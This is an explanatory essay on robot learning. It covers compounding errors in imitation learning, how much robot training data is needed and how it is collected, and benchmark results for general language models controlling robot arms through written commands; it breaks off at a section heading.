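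Even so, the team's simulation results depend heavily on the benchmark. The model succeeded in 93.6% of attempts on one set of two-armed tasks, RoboTwin 2.0, after training on hundreds of demonstrations of each task. On another, RoboDojo, it succeeded in 15.7%, and none of the models that *Meituan-Robotics-0* lists for comparison scored above 36% on RoboDojo's precision tasks.

### How errors compound

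Even with a perfect encoding, the robot would struggle to correct its errors, like a learner reversing a trailer. The operator always keeps the plug close to the right position, so the recordings rarely show how to bring it back after it drifts.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the limit of T²ε mistakes in T steps, where ε is the probability of a wrong choice in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, the imitator's first wrong choice takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it never finds its way back. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε, and a mistake at step t spoils the T − t + 1 steps that remain, counting step t itself. Adding up over all the steps gives

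ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

The expected damage grows with the square of the number of steps, T. Ross and Bagnell's limit is T²ε, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step. This limit is about twice the expected damage and grows at the same rate. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the damage would be only Tε.

For the plug, if ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 20 seconds of movement at 50 steps a second, the chance of making no mistakes is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%.

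| What happens after a mistake | Expected steps lost out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Later steps are unaffected | 1 |
| Each mistake costs 10 steps in total | 10 |
| The robot never recovers | 368 |
| Ross and Bagnell's limit, T²ε | 1,000 |

The limit is uninformative here because there are only 1,000 steps to lose, but the robot that never recovers still loses more than a third of them. Halving ε would lower the loss to about 213 steps.

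Improving accuracy on the operator's recordings is therefore a slow way to fix the problem. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which instead adds the expert's corrections of the imitator's own runs to the recordings. After enough rounds, the expected damage is about u × T × ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most damage a single mistake can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

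The size of u depends on how easily an expert could recover from a mistake. If the plug slips by a millimetre, an expert gets it back within a few steps, so u is small and the total damage stays near Tε. If a clumsy push snaps off the plug's plastic latch, u is as large as the rest of the task, and DAgger guarantees nothing better than plain copying does. ε might also be larger under DAgger than under plain copying, because the imitator has to cope with situations the expert would never get into.

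DAgger worked very well in an early test on a racing game, where the program steered using the screen image. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports that a program trained only to copy a human driver failed three or four times per lap. When trained on the same number of examples collected with DAgger, the program almost never failed, and adding more ordinary recordings never got the copying program to that level. The copying program had predicted the driver's steering about as well on new recordings as on its training recordings, so its prediction error could not have been used to predict that it would leave the road.

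### Later theory, in both directions

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the quadratic limit is too pessimistic for many tasks. The limit is stated for a given ε, but ε depends on the data. If the expert follows one rule throughout, a recording of 1,000 steps holds ten times as many examples of that rule as a recording of 100 steps. For a fixed number of recordings, ε shrinks roughly as 1/T, so T²ε grows only in proportion to T.

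In the favourable case, the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at any point in a run depends on the number of recordings and the complexity of the rule, but not on the length of the run. If 500 recordings bring that chance down to 2%, it stays near 2% whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000. When only the final result counts, longer tasks need not be harder to imitate. The imitator trains on the ordinary prediction loss and needs no further help from the expert.

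However, this argument holds only if the imitator can match the expert exactly, which is possible when it chooses between buttons or tokens but not when it chooses a distance in millimetres. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple case in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. From n points on a smooth curve, a learner can estimate the rest of the curve to within about 1/n, but the chance that it gets any new value exactly right is zero. Whether the imitation succeeds therefore depends on how the physical system responds to small errors.

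Simchowitz and colleagues proved that an imitator's error can grow exponentially, even in systems that settle down if left alone. Their proof uses two machines that behave identically along the expert's usual path, so recordings can't be used to tell them apart. Off that path, the correction that steadies one machine makes the other drift further. Doing nothing would be safe with both machines, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. An imitator will respond wrongly to one of the two once it drifts, provided that it copies the expert closely on the path, its responses change smoothly with the situation, and any randomness in them doesn't depend on the situation.

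In that family of systems, the error grows at least as fast as 5% per step, compounded, until it hits a ceiling. At this rate it increases a thousandfold in 142 steps, which take less than three seconds at 50 steps a second. In systems that don't settle down by themselves, the error doubles with each step and increases a thousandfold in ten steps. In those systems, no method that learns from the expert's recordings alone can avoid this growth.

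These are worst cases, and three methods can help avoid them in systems that do settle down. The robot can predict actions in chunks, so that it doesn't react to a small error during a chunk and amplify it. It can use diffusion, whose randomness varies with the situation. Or it can learn from recordings of an expert whose movements vary enough to show what happens off the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the first and third methods. Roboticists were already using chunks to limit compounding errors and make movement more consistent, and had adopted diffusion mostly to cope with operators who do the job in different ways.

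In simulations of the stable system from the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues found that an imitator trained by ordinary copying performed worse as training went on, even as its loss on held-out recordings fell. Random movements did better than every trained imitator, because the system settled by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues had designed the system to be hard, so the result is little evidence of how often real tasks behave this way. But together with the racing game and the curve-drawing test, it shows that a falling prediction loss on recorded movements is much weaker evidence of progress than a falling loss on text.

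Chunks also create a conflict that more computing power doesn't remove. Long chunks help while the arm moves through open air, because its motors hold it steady and there is little to react to. Once the plug touches the socket, the robot needs short chunks to react quickly, but these bring back the risk that small errors compound.

### Correcting a robot on its own mistakes

The third training stage in *Meituan-Robotics-0* is a modern form of DAgger. An operator can't specify the right values for 20 numbers 30 times a second while the robot is doing something else, so the operator watches and takes over when things go wrong. The model then trains on those takeovers along with the original demonstrations. On garment folding, neither Meituan's model nor Physical Intelligence's competing model, π0.5, succeeded even once after training only on 400 successful demonstrations. Adding 400 correction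 episodes made both much better.

For the network plug, Meituan's team added a procedure it calls Rollback. The operator pauses the robot just before it fails, sends it back along its own path to an earlier position, and shows the right way from there. The team now has a good and a bad continuation from the same starting point and trains the model on both, labelled accordingly. When the robot runs, the model computes a good and a bad chunk, and the controller moves from the bad one towards the good one and a little beyond:

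action = bad + 1.25 × (good − bad)

After 200 demonstrations and 450 correction episodes, the robot inserted the plug in 70% of 30 attempts. A rival method trained on the same data reached 60%, a gap of three attempts that could easily be luck. A progress score is more informative. It gives a third of a point each for grasping the cable, passing it to the other hand and inserting it. The average was 0.90, so the nine failed attempts must have earned two thirds of a point each, completing the grasp and the handover and failing only at the insertion. Accuracy to a fraction of a millimetre and quick reactions matter most when the plug touches the socket.

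### Why mistakes in text are cheaper

Errors compound in text too. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each output from its own previous one. With an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. Yet language models write long programs that work, in large part because a mistake does less damage in text than in physical control.

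A half-written program doesn't change while the model thinks. The model can run it, read the error message and rewrite the faulty line, and the wrong version does no damage. The extra work a mistake causes, which DAgger calls u, is a few hundred tokens. Written records are also full of mistakes and their repairs, such as bug reports, edits and replies that begin "no, that's wrong", so a model learns something about recovery from pretraining alone. By contrast, the demonstrations that Meituan's team collected contain only successes, so the team had to create the failures and repairs one by one, with a person at the controls. Rollback works only if the operator can put the scene back as it was. Otherwise, the team keeps the correction but loses the matching bad example.

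This advantage comes from being able to wait and undo, and not all work in text has it. An AI agent that sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file can't take it back, and a model talking to a customer on the phone can't stop for an hour to think. But some physical mistakes are easy to undo. A robot that drops a wooden block on a table can pick it up and try again, so in this respect stacking blocks is more like programming than like pushing a plug with a fragile latch into a socket.

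## How much robot data is needed

Robot recordings are scarce compared with text because a person has to operate the robot for every demonstration and correction. Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of remote-control robot recordings ran to about one year. At that pace, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized training set would be ready in 100,000 years.

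Goldberg's figure for the written record holds up. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly 12 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read them all. The waiting time deserves less weight, because it assumes that nobody finds a way to collect robot data faster. Goldberg doesn't expect to wait that long, and he used the figure to argue for putting partly hand-engineered robots to work now, so that they record data while they do something useful.

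### Hours of words and hours of movement

Collection sped up within a year. In July 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi presented a robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). That is 11.4 years of nonstop recording, which cuts the gap on Goldberg's scale from about 100,000-fold to about 9,000-fold. Four more years of tenfold annual growth would close it. But the people Xiaomi recorded did chores with handheld grippers instead of steering robots, so part of the increase comes from counting a different and cheaper kind of data.

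Hours are also a poor unit for comparing text with movement. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens. An hour of two-armed shirt folding produces about 190,000 tokens, even after compression with Pertsch and colleagues' method. At that rate, Xiaomi's recordings would make about 19 billion tokens, roughly 1/800 of what Meta used for Llama 3. But counting tokens overstates how much the robot data contains, because the fiftieth shirt looks much like the first, while an hour with an encyclopaedia can cover forty subjects. Nobody has a good measure of how much new information an hour of movement contains.

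Some totals also count the same hour several times. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model trained on about 38,100 hours of movement, all from public data sets recorded by others. But 24,808 of those hours are copies of 1,933 hours of human video, with one of fifteen robots drawn in place of the person's arms. *RoboJEPA* (2026), by Meta's Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, lists 15,022 hours of video but only 6,692 hours of movement, because several cameras often film the same arm. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), by Wu, Lu and colleagues at Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant, gives the plainest count. Its model, LingBot-VLA, was trained on about 20,000 hours of people steering nine kinds of two-armed robot.

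| Source | Headline hours | Hours of real robots moving | What makes up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 | none (a later training stage adds over 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots) | handheld grippers |
| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* | about 38,100 | about 7,800 | human video, copies of it with robots drawn in, simulation |
| Wu and colleagues | about 20,000 | about 20,000 | nothing |
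| Zholus and colleagues | 15,022 | about 6,200 | extra camera views, simulation |

By the strictest count, the largest dataset in the table contains about 2.3 years of data, roughly double Goldberg's figure. Whether the other hours are as useful depends on how well they substitute for robot time.

### Recording movement without a robot

A handheld gripper looks like a large pair of tongs with a camera attached. Someone takes two home and uses them to load the dishwasher or pack a bag, and software works out each gripper's path from the recording. Nobody has to buy, transport or repair a robot to collect the data. The recorded movements carry over to a robot fairly directly because the person uses the same two-fingered grip.

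Xiaomi's team cut its recordings into clips of equal length and had a vision-language model describe what changed in each clip, which took about two weeks for all 100,000 hours. The robot model then learned to produce the movement that leads from the current camera image to the described result. In a second stage, the team trained it on about 10,000 hours, mostly from real robots, with ordinary instructions in place of the descriptions. Developers train language models in a similar way, first on web text and then to follow requests.

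Filling Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years would take roughly 877 million hours of recording. At 20 dollars an hour, wages for the people recording would come to about 17.5 billion dollars, less than the largest technology companies each spend on data centres in a year. If handheld recordings are good enough, filling the gap depends mostly on whether somebody wants to pay for it. Robots may also need far less data than a language model, because robot models start from a vision-language model that can already recognise a shoe or a dishwasher.

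Video of bare hands is even cheaper, but it needs more conversion. The Qwen team starts with first-person footage and the positions of the finger joints. It places an imaginary gripper midway between the thumb and a point near the tips of the index and middle fingers, and sets the gripper's opening to the distance between the two points. Software then erases the person's arm, fills in the background and draws a robot arm making the same movement. People work faster than remote-controlled robots, so the team slows the footage by a factor of 1.7 to 4.

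Goldberg had doubted this would work. He put YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, but thought that recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture was too hard for the foreseeable future. The Qwen team's video partly supports him, because only 247 of its 1,933 hours came from ordinary first-person footage that software had analysed without help. Another 732 hours came from people wearing an Apple headset that tracked their fingers with several calibrated cameras, and the rest came from a project that recorded people for this purpose. Most video on the web has still not been used as a source of exact movements.

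A model can also learn from video by predicting what happens next, without recovering exact movements. *Ropedia W0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives one image and a moving stick figure of the hands, and generates the video that follows. It was trained on about 10,000 hours of human video, then on a mixture of human video and 3,000 hours of robot video. Because human hands and robot grippers both appear as stick figures, the model can apply what it learned about one to the other. After this training, it predicted a new robot's video better with 1% of that robot's recordings than the same network did with all of the recordings but without the training. The comparison measures how closely the predicted pictures match the real ones, not whether a robot can do a task.

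The strongest claim of this kind comes from a company selling the result. Dream Labs' founders report in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that a video-based model given 30 minutes of recordings from a new robot carried out tasks that nobody had shown it. They say this used to take hundreds or thousands of hours. The start-up now sells access to a successor that controls some unfamiliar two-armed robots without any recordings from them, and it shows videos of testers in a dozen places using it to stack cups or fold a box. The videos don't show how often it fails. But if 30 minutes of recordings is enough for many robots, this method reduces the need for robot data far more than faster collection could.

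### Whether cameras record the right things

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued from the sheer volume of vision that text is too thin a source. In a post in March 2024 he reckoned that each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, at about 10 bytes a second per fibre. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is

2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes × 57,600,000 seconds ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

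He estimated the training text of a large language model at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth of what the child receives. In later talks he assumed about 1 byte a second per fibre, which gives the child only about five times as much data as the model.

The comparison also depends on how much of the data is new. Bytes measure a channel's capacity, and a child's view of the kitchen barely changes from one moment to the next, so the amount of new information is much smaller. LeCun replies that a learner needs this redundancy, because nobody can learn to predict something that has no regularities. That is a fair reply, but it means we can't use the byte count to determine how much a robot would learn from the same footage.

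The child's 16,000 hours are a more useful number for robotics, because four-year-olds can do up buttons after that much experience. A hundred thousand hours of robot data is therefore not obviously too little for a learner as efficient as a child. But today's models are far less efficient, and a child also has a body shaped by evolution. More importantly, the child spends those hours touching things and feeling the result.

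Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1970s, criticises companies such as Tesla and Figure in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) for training humanoid robots on video of people's hands. He argues that learning from raw data succeeded for speech, images and text because engineers had already spent decades finding compact ways to record and transmit them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, and Brooks thinks it is probably "dumb" to expect dexterity from data that leaves touch out.

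The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still see everything and feel the rest of her hand. The anaesthetic removed touch signals that a camera would not record.

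Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a stake in the answer, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why anyone would need those if humanoids are coming. The woman in the video was slow and clumsy without touch, but she did eventually light the match.

Xiaomi's results count against the broadest version of his argument. Its robots act on camera images and the position of their own arms, and one test was putting away shoes, a task with a good deal of contact. A version trained first on 20,000 hours of handheld recordings succeeded 75% of the time, while one that skipped that stage and went straight to the second never succeeded. But a shoe doesn't need precise handling, and putting one away with a two-fingered gripper is much less demanding than lighting a match.

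Some touch data exists. RH20T, a public data set in the Qwen team's collection, contains about 1,100 hours of robot work with force measurements, and Liu and colleagues recorded about an hour of touch on a humanoid's hands. Together, these are around 1% of the size of Xiaomi's collection. Brooks is right that companies are collecting mostly visual data, and the match argument suggests that the shortage of touch data will matter most in tasks where the fingers hide what they are doing.

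### What more hours buy

Three groups have measured what happens when they add data. Xiaomi's team trained its 5-billion-parameter model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of handheld recordings, put each version through the same second stage of training, and tested it on four household chores in homes it had never seen. The model succeeded 26% of the time with only the second stage, 53% with 2,500 hours of recordings first, and 75% with 20,000. Doubling the recordings from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 percentage points. The team lacked the computing budget to run this comparison at 100,000 hours, so the results don't cover the effect of the other 80,000.

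The team also varied the model's size while keeping the data fixed at 20,000 hours. Enlarging the model reduced the error in predicted movements much less than adding data did, and the team concluded that data was the main bottleneck. The success rates support that less clearly. They rose from 61% to 79% as the model grew from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, about 9 points per doubling, compared with about 7 points for each doubling of the data from 2,500 hours up. By that measure, doubling the model and doubling the data are about equally useful, at least over this range.

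Pretraining also made new tasks easier to learn. The team gave its model an average of 9 hours of demonstrations on each of four difficult jobs: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. The model succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts (75%), while Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 (40%) with the same demonstrations. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't isolate the value of more hours, because Xiaomi's model had already trained on over 7,200 hours of data from the company's own robots.

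Wu and colleagues varied the amount of real robot data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested the results on 25 tasks. Success kept rising with more data and showed no sign of levelling off. But on a set of 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations of each, LingBot-VLA succeeded in only about 17% of attempts and π0.5 in 13%, and many tasks had a success rate of zero. In simulation, on a different set of tasks, LingBot-VLA scored almost 89%.

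Zholus and colleagues came closest to the kind of law that forecasters use for language models. Their system, RoboJEPA, follows a design that LeCun proposed. It predicts how the camera view will change after a movement, in compressed form, and chooses the movements whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. They trained versions from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the best error at each amount of computation C:

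error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is an error that no amount of computation removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. A fit on models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the error of the 4- and 8-billion versions. The fitted E was only just below the error the best models had already reached, so the group judged RoboJEPA close to saturation on its existing data and training method.

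When the group trained its models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, the estimated floor fell, and success at reaching around an obstacle began to follow a regular curve. On a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts but completed a pick-and-place in only 27%. The model also took several seconds to plan a movement, which is too slow to free a plug that has caught on its socket.

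### The price of precision

Putting a shoe on a shelf allows an error of a centimetre or more. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more data robots need as the tolerance shrinks. They worked entirely in simulation, varying the tolerance while keeping the same learning method, a standard diffusion model that copies demonstrations.

The main task was to push a square peg into a square hole with 4 to 10 millimetres of clearance. In the others, the arm stacked slender blocks or rolled a ball into a target area. Scripts with access to the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations for the peg and the blocks, and a program trained by reinforcement learning produced those for the ball. The group trained more than 100 models, using about 20 hours of GPU time for each, and tested each one in rounds of 100 attempts. They reported the average of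 each model's three best rounds, which slightly inflates the success rates.

At any one tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations N:

failure rate = e^b × N^a

The constants a and b depend on the tolerance. For the peg, a was −0.72 at 10 millimetres and −0.19 at 4 millimetres. Doubling the demonstrations therefore removes 39% of the failures at 10 millimetres but only 12% at 4. Halving the failures takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and 38 times as many at 4.

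To find how many demonstrations a 90% success rate requires, set the failure rate to 0.1 and solve for N:

ln N = (ln 0.1 − b) / a

At 10 millimetres, b is 5.08, so ln N = (−2.303 − 5.08) / −0.72 ≈ 10.25, and N is about 28,000. At 4 millimetres, b is 1.35, so ln N = (−2.303 − 1.35) / −0.19 ≈ 19.2, and N is about 220 million. If each demonstration lasts ten seconds, recording takes about 80 hours for the loose hole and 70 years for the tight one.

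Xu and colleagues then fitted a second formula to the number of demonstrations needed at each clearance P:

ln N = m / (P − c) + n

Here m and n are constants for a given success rate, and c is a limit in millimetres. As P approaches c, the denominator approaches zero and the demand for data grows without bound, faster than any exponential. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. With the published constants for 90% success (m = 28.62 and n = 7.42), the two formulas give these requirements:

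| Clearance | Demonstrations, from the failure-rate formula | Demonstrations, from the clearance formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 28,000 | 70,000 |
| 7 mm | 100,000 | 790,000 |
| 6 mm | 470,000 | 4.2 million |
| 5 mm | 2.3 million | 82 million |
| 4 mm | 220 million | 57 billion |

The two columns should nearly match, because the group fitted the clearance formula to numbers it had calculated from the failure-rate formula. They differ by a factor of 2.5 at 10 millimetres and about 250 at 4, which rounding can't explain. Both columns rise very steeply, so the qualitative finding still holds, but the 4-millimetre figures aren't accurate to within a factor of 100.

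They are also extreme extrapolations. The group gives 200 to 2,000 demonstrations as examples of how much it trained on. At 2,000, the failure-rate formula implies success rates of 32% in the loose hole and 9% in the tight one, far below 90%. The exponent, −0.19, is published to only two decimal places, and rounding alone makes it compatible with anything from about 140 million to 380 million demonstrations. The formula also can't hold over the whole range, because at 5 millimetres it gives a failure rate above 100% for fewer than about 3,200 demonstrations.

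The limit c moved whenever the group changed the rest of the system:

- Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres.
- Varying only the starting positions of the objects, while keeping their sizes and angles fixed, lowered it to 1.00.
- Changing the expert lowered it to 1.27.

The most instructive change was replacing the expert. The original expert lined the peg up twice at the mouth of the hole before pushing, and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. The replacement pushed straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the group kept only its successes. Its demonstrations were easier to copy because they were less ambiguous. A model given only the current image can't predict whether the original expert will adjust again or push, because the peg looks much the same in both cases.

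For forecasts, this means a fixed recipe can stall at some tolerance no matter how many demonstrations a company buys. A better sensor or a clearer teacher can then help more than a thousandfold increase in data. Model size matters too. On the ball task, a small network did not improve regularly with more data until the group enlarged it. Xu and colleagues also found that the error in copying the expert's movements didn't reliably track success, which is a reason for caution about Xiaomi's conclusion from movement error.

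Meituan's robot usually managed to plug in a network cable, which needs a much finer fit than a literal limit of 2.35 millimetres would allow. It had help from pretraining on other robot work and from corrections of its own errors. A real socket also helps by guiding a slightly misaligned plug into place. Xu and colleagues tested none of these aids, and they suggest trying corrections and reinforcement learning next. Their law describes how much data precision requires when a robot learns from scratch by copying successful demonstrations.

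Factories have reached much finer tolerances for decades without training data, because engineers work out the geometry and forces in advance. Goldberg wants to combine that kind of engineering with learned models, so that robots become reliable enough to put to work and can then record data as they do it. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has done this with machines that sort parcels. In four years they recorded 22 years of data on more than 100 million parcels, about twice the length of Xiaomi's collection. The data covers one job in a few kinds of building, so it is a poor substitute for 11 years in homes, shops and offices. Goldberg hopes that each skill makes a related one easier to learn, and Ambi has used its sorting data to teach its machines to stack parcels.

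## Language models that control robots through written commands

A robot needs far fewer recordings if it relies on a model that gained its know-how elsewhere. In autumn 2026 researchers began connecting robots directly to general language models, the same ones people use to write code. By late November two of them ranked above every specialised robot model in one of the main indexes.

The idea dates from 2022, when Google's SayCan system used a language model to split a request such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, starting with fetching a rag. Other software had to produce the movements. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that producing them was the bigger bottleneck. The newer models specify the movements themselves.

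### How a model steers an arm

The model works in a loop:

1. It receives the instruction, a description of the robot, the current camera images and readings such as the position of the gripper.
2. It writes a command. This can be a target position for the gripper in centimetres, or a short program that calculates one.
3. Conventional software works out the joint angles that put the gripper there, and a motor controller moves the joints.
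4. The cameras take new pictures, and the model compares them with what it intended and writes the next command.

Engineers call the calculation in step 3 inverse kinematics. Suppose an arm has two segments of 30 centimetres each, and the hand is straight ahead at a distance of d centimetres from the shoulder. The angle θ by which the elbow bends away from straight follows from

cos θ = (d² − 1,800) / 1,800

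The model only has to write "5 centimetres forward". If the hand starts 40 centimetres from the shoulder, carrying out that command means opening the elbow from a bend of about 96 degrees to about 83, while turning the shoulder by 7 degrees to keep the hand moving in a straight line.

Language models do worse at controlling robots when they have to write joint angles than when they write target positions or directions and distances. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a team led by the Chinese company SenseTime, tested this with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. On RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark on which Meituan's robot model succeeded 15.7% of the time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15.6% of attempts when it wrote target positions, 18.1% when it wrote directions and distances, and 9.7% when it wrote joint angles. Letting it choose to write one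 to four movements before looking again raised the figure for target positions to 20.0% and more than halved the number of tokens. Making it always write four lowered the figure to 11.4%.

People therefore contribute a lot by choosing the commands. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites CaP-X, a benchmark of coding agents in which success depended on the building blocks the designers provided. In the SenseTime-led team's tests on a robot with five-fingered hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp something, then succeeded three times out of three after a person wrote ready-made grasping movements for it. But a fixed list of commands can also lower performance. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that Astra succeeded only 25% of the time on a simple test when it had to pick from a list of predefined movements. When it steered by camera images instead, it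 reached 90% on a harder test, where conventional control software reached 30%.

Controlling a robot through written commands mostly removes the need for a large record of robot movement, because the model's general training covers cups, geometry and programming, and ordinary software does the arithmetic for the joints. The model can also make up for some of the missing practice by trying again when feedback on the gripper's position shows a mistake. Two of the four conditions still apply in full. The commands have to come fast enough for the work, and there must be a way to tell whether the task succeeded. On a real robot, the model usually has to judge that from pictures.

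### The jump in autumn 2026

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models only as the planner of a household robot, not as the controller of its movements, and found them well behind people. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the leading models could not control a humanoid without a controller trained in advance for that body. On a good run, though, a model could write its own tools and slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze. Anthropic's composite score for robot control had risen from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

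In the week after OpenAI released Astra, an employee in its robotics group connected the model to a cheap robot arm and gave it paintbrushes. By the fifth attempt it had painted a recognisable Golden Gate Bridge. Paintings are hard to score, but *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describes two tests with 20 attempts each. Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice.

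The best measurement of progress since then comes from Ember-0, a test by the robotics infrastructure company XDOF. A real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each, and people label every failed grasp and collision. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts in September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% in November. The difference, roughly 94 successes out of 480 against 198, is far too large to be due to chance. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%, but this accounts for only 5 of the 21.6 points gained, so the other fifteen tasks must have improved by almost 18 points on average.

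Two of the new successes were tying a knot in a rope and unfolding a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 attempts. Cloth is hard to write a program for in advance because it changes shape with every pull. But a T-shirt lying on a table keeps its shape while the model computes, which matters because XDOF's robot had no sense of touch and waited an average of 10.1 seconds for each new set of movements, down from 15 seconds in September.

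In October, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had the models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which they controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted each task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

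Astra had perfect scores at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought. But over 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The piano's keys and the abacus's beads are in fixed places, and the difficult part is working out the answer.

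The widest comparison is the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one rating, like a chess rating. A system rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 2,051 points, and another general language model is second. For two years, the odds that the top system would outscore π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

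Those odds now stand at about 100 to 1, which means that Astra would almost always come out ahead on a given benchmark, though perhaps only by a little. It doesn't mean that Astra can do a hundred times as much. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

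### Near-perfect in simulation

The SenseTime-led team tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks, under the most favourable conditions of any of these tests. Before each task, the model could study the recorded demonstrations that specialised models train on, and write itself notes, sample movements and small programs. It was also allowed up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on two families of household and tabletop tasks (LIBERO and SIMPLE), 87.3% of the time on one set of tasks for dexterous hands, and 81.9% of the time on RoboDojo.

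On four tasks from SIMPLE, the notes raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% without any extra steps. On RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled the success rate. According to the team, the model notices a failed grasp, changes its approach and tries again, so a longer episode gives it more chances to succeed. Correction episodes had also helped Meituan's robot, but a person had to supply those corrections.

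Some failures persisted despite the extra steps, which help very little after a mistake that can't be undone. When the model had to hang a mug on a peg, the robot's head camera showed the handle overlapping the peg. The model treated this as success, and the mug ended up on the table. In another task, a cup tipped over early on. The model set it upright and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid stayed on the table and the attempt failed. A third robot had already hung up a pair of headphones when it went back to adjust one earcup and pulled them off the stand.

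The team then put Astra on eight real robots, with no demonstrations, a human-written description of the robot, and normally an hour per attempt. Together with the earlier trials on a cheap arm, the results make a clear order of difficulty:

| Task for GPT-6 Astra on a real robot | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block into a bowl | 19 of 20 | 虎嗅网 |
| Pick up rigid objects and place them | 17 of 18 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
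| Fold a cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Drive around and find things | 9 of 23 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Fit a puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 | 虎嗅网 |
| Insert a plug | 0 of 11 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |

If the true success rate were 24%, eleven failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, so they don't prove that the plug is impossible. Meituan's robot succeeded 70% of the time with its network plug, but its developers had recorded 650 episodes of that one job. So a general model can now replace robot recordings when the objects are solid and the tolerance is loose, but as of October nobody had shown that it could do so for a tight fit.

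That may already have begun to change. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds within three months. Astra's perfect score at seating a part on the simulated cart also suggests improvement.

### Slow and expensive

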